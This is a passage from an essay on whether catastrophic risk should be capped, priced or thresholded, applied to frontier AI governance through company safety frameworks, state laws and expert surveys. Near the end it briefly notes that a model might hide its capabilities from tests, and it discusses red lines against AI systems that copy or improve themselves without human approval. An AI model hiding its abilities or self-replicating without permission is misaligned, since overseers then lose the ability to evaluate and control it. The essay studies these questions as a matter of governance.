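The debate about moral status offers a different kind of compromise. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* proposes the moderate discontinuity view, on which moral status should change only moderately at the threshold and the remaining differences should depend on distance from it. In an example from the paper, the threshold is at 5 on a scale for some property, such as the capacity for autonomy. On the view the paper rejects, a being at 4 has a moral status of 4 and a being at 6 has a status of 10.

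For risk, this suggests a small fixed charge J for crossing the line and a further charge r for each unit of probability beyond it:

B(x) − J − r(p(x) − c) if p(x) > c, and B(x) if p(x) ≤ c.

Let J be 1 billion dollars and r be 500 trillion. Option B's charge is then 1.5 billion dollars, so the government chooses B. At a risk of 2 in 10,000, the charge is 51 billion, of which only 1 billion comes from crossing the line. A jump remains, but it can change the choice only between options that are otherwise within about a billion dollars of each other. This largely answers the sharpness objection. The placement objection still applies, but a badly placed line now does little harm.

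The paper's argument also counts against the strict cap. The paper concludes that all persons cannot be equal if every person also ranks far above every animal, because some persons and some animals are close to the threshold. Similarly, a strict cap treats all risks below the line as equally acceptable and all risks above it as far worse. If the line marks only a modest change and the risks below it are equal, then a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 can be only slightly worse than no risk at all. Anyone who finds that implausible has to treat some risks below the line as worse than others.

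The reason for having J at all is less clear. The paper keeps a threshold partly because, if moral status rose with autonomy, people with more autonomy would count for more than people with less. Nobody has a comparable reason to treat risks of 0.01 and 0.99 in 10,000 as equal. Practical convenience aside, the case for keeping a threshold therefore seems weaker for risk than for moral status.

### What softening gives up

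A strict cap forbids a 1 in 3 chance of extinction whatever the benefit, which was much of its appeal. The rule with a modest jump would allow the gamble for a benefit of about 167 trillion dollars, less than two years of world output. Under the squared penalty with a charge of 1 trillion dollars at twice the cap, the benefit would have to be about 11 million trillion dollars. The squared penalty is therefore the best candidate for a softer limit, because it is small just above the cap and becomes prohibitive as the risk grows.

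But the penalty for the same increase in risk varies. Raising the probability of catastrophe from zero to 1 in 10,000 adds no penalty, raising it from 1 to 2 in 10,000 adds 1 trillion dollars, and raising it from 2 to 3 in 10,000 adds 3 trillion. Each step adds the same chance of the same catastrophe, so a defender has to explain why the later steps are worse. The penalty can also still favor lotteries, as the cap can. R now scores minus 900 billion dollars, but a coin flip between S and R still beats M because the flip's total risk is exactly 1 in 10,000, which carries no penalty.

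If the charge is simply proportional to p, both problems disappear, because there is no line to place and no jump to explain. Each way of softening the cap becomes such a charge if taken far enough. The penalty becomes kp when c is zero and the square is removed. If the unknown limit is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then F(p) = p and the charge is Dp. With α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, pL, which the government can charge for instead of capping. If the line is at zero and the jump is removed, only rp remains. But a proportional charge leaves nothing of the middle path, because the government is back to maximising expected value. It will accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction whenever the benefit is more than a third of the price it has put on extinction.

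## Why institutions may still want a sharp line, and what AI governance does

Lawmakers pick a speed limit, such as 55 miles per hour, from a range of sensible values because they need a number that drivers can remember and police can enforce. The limit does not imply that driving at 56 is morally wrong. A defender of caps could say the same about 1 in 10,000. The number would be arbitrary as a claim about ethics, but it could still be a good rule for people who reason imperfectly and are sometimes tempted to cheat.

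Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, tests this defence on American risk regulation. Adler defines a "de minimis" test broadly, as any part of a decision procedure that makes the choice depend at least partly on whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold. A catastrophe cap fits this definition. So do the 1-in-a-million limits on cancer risk that several US agencies use, and the practice of building levees to withstand floods up to the size that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in a given year.

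### No line for ideal decision-makers

Adler starts with ideal moral theory, which gives norms for people who reason perfectly and always do what morality requires. Suppose an official of this kind wants to maximise expected social welfare. For any outcome O, such as a catastrophe, the expected welfare from choosing option A is

P(O | A) × W(O, A) + (1 − P(O | A)) × W(not O, A),

where W(O, A) is the expected welfare if the official chooses A and O happens, and W(not O, A) is the expected welfare if O does not happen. As the probability of O falls, the first term smoothly loses weight. The formula is the same at every probability, so the official has no use for a threshold. A threshold rule might give nearly the same answers, but Adler points out that this is no reason to use it if the full calculation costs nothing. The argument also works if the official cares only about health.

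Adler argues that people who believe in rights don't need a threshold, though it is natural to think that I wrong you only if I expose you to more than some minimum risk. In Adler's example, someone plays Russian roulette on you for thrills, using a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and the bomb kills you. The low probability hardly excuses this. Most small risks, such as the risk to pedestrians when someone drives to work, are excused by the benefit they bring, and Adler thinks a theory of rights should refer to that benefit directly.

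For example, suppose a polluting factory process kills 10 people a year on average and saves 70 million dollars compared with a cleaner one. At 6 million dollars a life, the deaths are a loss of 60 million dollars. A believer in rights thinks that the benefits of endangering others must be several times the expected harm, so a ratio of 7 to 6 is too low. If the risk fell a hundredfold and the savings stayed the same, the ratio would be about 117 to 1, and the process might be permissible. But if the savings also fell a hundredfold, the ratio would return to 7 to 6 and the process would be wrong again, even though each person's risk was a hundred times smaller.

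This view is stricter than expected value, but it does not cap the risk. If benefits must be at least m times the expected harm, and a catastrophe is as bad as losing V dollars, then a project with risk p needs a benefit of at least m × p × V. This is equivalent to counting each catastrophe as a loss of mV dollars, so a large enough benefit could still justify the risk.

Adler also considers theories that derive morality from a hypothetical contract. Like the official, parties who maximise their own expected utility have no use for a threshold. Parties who judge each option by its worst possible outcome would not use one either, because they would consider every outcome with a nonzero probability. Adler leaves open whether altruistic parties, or parties choosing general rules rather than single policies, might agree on a threshold.

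### Rules for people who make mistakes

Nobody can carry out the ideal calculation, which requires a probability for every possible history of the world. A threshold can therefore save effort. An agency might estimate the risk from each hazard and do a full analysis only when someone's risk is above 1 in a million.

Adler accepts that some tests like this are probably justified but doubts that anyone knows how to identify them. Tossing a coin would save even more effort, and so would ignoring every hazard that gives nobody more than a 1 in 10 chance of cancer, but both would be terrible policies. An agency could use a shortcut only when the effort it saves is worth more than the mistakes it causes, but it would have to do the full analysis to find out what those mistakes are. The standard theory of when information is worth gathering doesn't help, because applying it means repeating the full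 analysis for every result the information might bring.

This difficulty seems manageable for ordinary hazards. An agency could do the full analysis for a sample of chemicals, see how often the shortcut went wrong, and use the shortcut for the rest if the results were good. But a limit on the probability of extinction would give the agency few decisions to sample, and if a mistake caused extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

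A cap saves a regulator from having to decide how bad a catastrophe would be in dollars, V. That could be a great help to a committee whose members would never agree on V. But someone still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, p(x), and that may be the hardest part for a new technology.

The other defence of thresholds is that they make it harder for officials to cheat. Even if morality calls for a careful weighing of costs and benefits, officials may be biased or too close to the industry they regulate. Lawmakers might then do better to enact a crude rule that courts can enforce than a subtle one that courts cannot. Adler agrees that the best law can differ from the best moral theory for this reason, but doubts that a probability threshold is the right kind of crude rule. It is easy to check whether a car is going 55 miles an hour or whether the President is 35. Checking whether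 an agency has estimated a probability correctly is, in Adler's words, "orders of magnitude more difficult". Replacing the number with words such as "highly unlikely" would make checking harder still, because people disagree about which probabilities the words cover.

Adler adds that there is no good evidence that risk assessments are harder to manipulate than cost-benefit analyses. A defender of caps can partly answer this by pointing out that a cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophic risk also has to include the probability of catastrophe. Anyone who can manipulate that estimate can manipulate the analysis too, and can also adjust the benefits and V. With a cap, the regulator has fewer numbers to check.

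But a cap makes cheating much more profitable near the line. The developers of option B, with its risk of 1.01 in 10,000, could gain a project worth 90 billion dollars by lowering their estimate by 1 in a million. If they instead had to pay a charge proportional to the risk, at 500 trillion dollars per catastrophe, the same adjustment would save them only 500 million dollars, or 180 times less.

Experience would not expose the cheating either. If no catastrophe has happened in n years and the risk has been constant, we can only be 95 per cent confident that the annual probability is below about 3/n. Confirming a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Aviation regulators learn much faster, because airliners fly millions of hours every year.

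### Speed limits and votes

Ellis also discusses speed limits in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, but focuses on their purpose rather than how easy they are to enforce. In Ellis's example, a driver breaks the limit on a deserted road to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. Nobody would expect the law to punish this driver as severely as it could. Other excuses for speeding are plainly bad, and people disagree about where the good ones begin. But they know which considerations are relevant, because the limit exists to protect people from death and injury, and the driver broke it to save a life.

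Ellis makes this point about exceptions, but it also applies to the limit itself. A government can compare deaths and journey times under speed limits of 50 and 70, and can defend choosing 50 over 70 even if it cannot defend choosing 50 over 51. A cap on the probability of catastrophe has a purpose too, so the same method should at least narrow the range of reasonable numbers. But because the method weighs benefits against losses, it would also justify exceptions when the benefits are large enough, as it does for the heart attack.

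A regulator could refuse to make exceptions because every company would claim to deserve one. This is a good reason for a strict rule, but only for institutions, since an ideal decision-maker would not need to worry about false claims. But if companies can exaggerate their benefits, they can also understate their risks, and nobody can measure p(x) directly.

Perhaps a vote could settle the number. Cook wants to base moral thresholds on the judgements of a whole society, and thinks of each threshold as a range. For example, killing one person to save others might be forbidden if it saves fewer than 50 lives, optional between 50 and 100, and required above 100. The range starts where people on average become unsure what is right and ends where they become sure again. Cook would set the ranges separately for each culture, and has no detailed method for collecting the judgements.

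A range is easy to apply to risk. It resembles the British approach to nuclear safety, which leaves room for judgement between an upper and a lower threshold. Averaging people's limits is more problematic. Suppose three people would accept an annual risk of extinction of at most 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The mean is about 3.4 in 10,000, which depends almost entirely on the most tolerant person. The median is 1 in 100,000, which is about 34 times stricter. Separate thresholds for each culture would not work at all, because the culture with the loosest limit on extinction would impose its risk on everybody else.

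Still, a democratic decision can settle the exact number in a law, though not in a moral theory. Agreement on a number does not supply a reason for it, which was the earlier objection to Cook's proposal, but a legislature doesn't need a reason for choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1.02 in 10,000, provided it has the authority to choose and both numbers are in a defensible range. The placement objection is therefore weaker against a cap chosen by a legitimate public body than against one that a company has chosen for itself.

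### Advice on risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues make the institutional case for what they call risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They give five reasons to have them:

- They refer directly to the harm that society cares about.
- They allow a company to apply one standard to different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
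- They make it more likely that companies will act on their risk estimates.
- They stop a company from deciding, after it has seen an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.
- They leave companies free to look for cheaper or better safety measures.

A price on risk would also have several of these advantages. The fourth is the best argument for a line, because a company that commits to a number in advance has less room to argue later, whereas under a price it could still exaggerate the benefits. It is also a good reply to the placement objection, because the commitment requires a number that is fixed beforehand and roughly right, not one that is better than every nearby number.

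The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest mostly on models and expert opinion. Researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues also mention that AI has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences, and that setting a threshold involves hard value judgements, such as how much weight to give future generations.

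They also worry that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. This weakens the fourth advantage, because a company that can no longer adjust the limit may adjust the estimate instead. As a partial remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate different parts of the risk. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much an AI system helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total.

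They conclude that thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which might have a right of veto. The company could also consider other factors, including whether a competitor was about to release a similar system.

This advice largely answers the sharpness objection. If a system at 1.01 in 10,000 gets an extra round of tests and a system at 0.99 does not, few people would find that modest difference strange. But following the advice loses much of the benefit of committing in advance, because a company that is allowed to weigh the threshold against its competitors' plans can justify exceeding it. Giving the final decision to a regulator would help, although the regulator would need its own way of weighing risks against benefits.

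### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries mostly copy one another's limits. Even so, the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. Copying can also spread errors in units. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats Koessler and colleagues' mistaken "per plant-year" for the British nuclear thresholds.

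Some regulators have derived a number from a comparison. One US goal for nuclear reactors, which Adler cites, is that their accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of prompt death that people nearby face from other accidents. That works out at 1 in 2 million a year. The comparison makes the goal easier to understand, but somebody still had to choose the 0.1 per cent.

Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit aviation brings for each death it causes, using company revenues to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to shipping. They chose aviation because it has good data and an excellent safety record. Koessler and colleagues doubt that the same method would work for AI, because revenues may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

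The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed limiting the probability of an AI catastrophe to 1 in 100 million a year, based on nuclear power standards. In the square-root example, this cap implied a price of 6.25 million dollars a life, far closer to official values than the price implied by a cap of 1 in 10,000. But confirming from experience that AI met the limit would take about 300 million years without a catastrophe, so a regulator would have to rely entirely on calculations. The risk people tolerate from a reactor also presumably depends partly on how much they value electricity, which is a poor guide to the value of AI.

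Experts are not agreed on how to choose the number either. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. Answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should scrutinise it further before deployment | 1.49 |
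| Companies may play down risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| There should be only a single risk threshold, for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

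So the experts wanted a line for unacceptable risk but did not, on average, support a strict rule against crossing it. Schuett and colleagues say this is mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. In a public consultation alongside the survey, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The experts mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), but showed no support for inferring them from the risks people accept in daily life (−0.02). They strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08). The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results may overstate enthusiasm for them.

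### Harm without a probability

Companies have nevertheless been setting the thresholds themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve AI developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

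Two of the policies quantified the harm. xAI's referred to more than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither policy gave a value for c, the cap on the probability of such harm that the company would accept.

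The laws also set no numerical limit on probability. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people or 1 billion dollars and referred to "unreasonable" risk. Critics could ask why the line is at 50 people in one state and 100 in the other, but neither law specifies what probability makes a risk "material" or "unreasonable".

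According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own published framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that states no probability limit cannot be found to have exceeded one, so such a law may give companies a reason to stay vague.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin for errors in their assessments, later improvements in the system, and safeguards that fail. Developers may express a risk as a score, as a probability distribution or in a grid of probability and severity. The code's example of a numerical entry is "X–Y%" combined with "X–Y EUR damage", but the code does not specify what X and Y should be.

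A safety margin moves the line but does not remove it. If the cap is 1 in 10,000 and the margin is a factor of ten, the company has to stop at an estimate of 1 in 100,000, and a critic can still ask why an estimate just above that is treated differently from one just below. But evidence about how wrong past estimates have been can help justify the size of the margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the margin.

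Leaving out the probability protects a company from the charge that its number is arbitrary, but the company still chooses a level of risk, because every release carries some probability of catastrophe and a company that goes ahead has accepted it. If the company published a cap, an outsider could compare it with the benefits available and work out how heavily the company weighs catastrophe against them, which is impossible when no probability is published.

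Some policies also measure risk against what other companies are doing. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company might lower its requirements if a competitor had already developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. Each developer could reason this way and let its standards slip to match careless competitors, while the total risk kept rising. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they prevent this slippage by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

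### Do capability thresholds avoid the objection?

Most developers rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safety measures when a model reaches a set level of ability. A threshold might be based on how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or how well it carries out cyberattacks. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testing a model's abilities is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster.

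The connection with a cap is simple if a model's abilities can be placed on a scale. Let k be the level of ability and p(k) the probability of catastrophe at that level, with given safeguards. If p(k) rises with k, a cap of c corresponds to the level k* at which

p(k*) = c.

A company that derives its capability threshold from a cap therefore has to justify c and estimate how risk depends on ability. A company that picks k* directly still accepts a probability of p(k*), whether or not it knows the value, so its threshold implies a cap, just as a binding cap implies a price.

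The implied caps may also differ. Suppose a company's threshold for biological abilities corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, and its threshold for cyberattacks to a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the company is probably spending too much on preventing one and too little on preventing the other, like the two firms with different shadow prices. Koessler and colleagues warn of this inconsistency and suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as how many people are trying to do harm. If the number of attackers doubled, p(k) could double too while the threshold stayed the same.

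Capability thresholds can be less arbitrary than caps on probability, because abilities sometimes have natural breaks and probability has none. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1 per cent chance of completing the fifth. The attack then has a 0.7 per cent chance of success. A model that raises the chance at the fifth step to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to 59 per cent, which is a good reason to draw a line at that ability. If models improved at the fifth step gradually, though, the overall chance would rise in proportion, and there would be no obvious place to draw the line.

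Actual thresholds are rarely tied to a break of this kind. Stelling and colleagues found that most were vague, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself was one of the more precise. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. The choice of a fifth rather than a quarter is still open to the arbitrariness objection.

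The sharpness objection is weaker here, at least while safeguards are available. If a model just over the line needs an extra $100 million of security, its developer has to spend that money but can continue the project. But if no safeguards are good enough, the developer may have to stop, and a tiny difference in ability then has the same drastic effect as a tiny difference in probability under a strict cap. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts on the whole favoured pausing in that situation (0.83).

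Capability thresholds also partly address Adler's worry about compliance, because outsiders can repeat a test. But these tests are still far less reliable than a speedometer. The experts agreed that the limits of current tests make it hard to set and apply capability thresholds (1.21), and a model might hide what it can do.

Some scientists have proposed "red lines", which forbid certain abilities regardless of safeguards. A 2024 statement by Western and Chinese researchers includes one that rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves without people's explicit approval and help. Whether a system can copy itself without permission is closer to a yes-or-no question than whether its risk is above 1 in 10,000, so this line is less open to the placement objection. Another forbids systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. To enforce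 it, a regulator would have to decide how large an increase is substantial and justify not allowing slightly more.
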